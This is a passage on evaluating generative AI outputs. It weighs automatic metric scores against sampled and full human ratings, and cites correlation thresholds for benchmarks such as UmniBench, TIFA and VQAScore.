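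Combining an automatic score with a sample of human ratings suits public leaderboards, purchasing decisions and research claims, where a wrong average could mislead many people but one misjudged picture does little harm. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the automatic score is worth including if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, but that it is better to use the human ratings alone if *ρ*² is below 0.2. *ρ*² is 0.69 for UmniBench's reported correlation, 0.36 for TIFA's best and 0.22 for VQAScore's on GenAI-Bench.

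People should review every output when one missed failure could seriously hurt someone. A corrected average does not show which outputs are dangerous, and a random sample can easily miss rare ones. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Kim names safety assessment and mental health as areas where expert ratings should remain the standard.

*EuroExec* notes that even with full human review, a different group of evaluators would produce different numbers. It therefore makes sense for more than one person to review the most serious cases. If there are too many outputs to review, an automatic score can help decide which ones people see first, but a good score should not be enough to declare the unreviewed ones safe.
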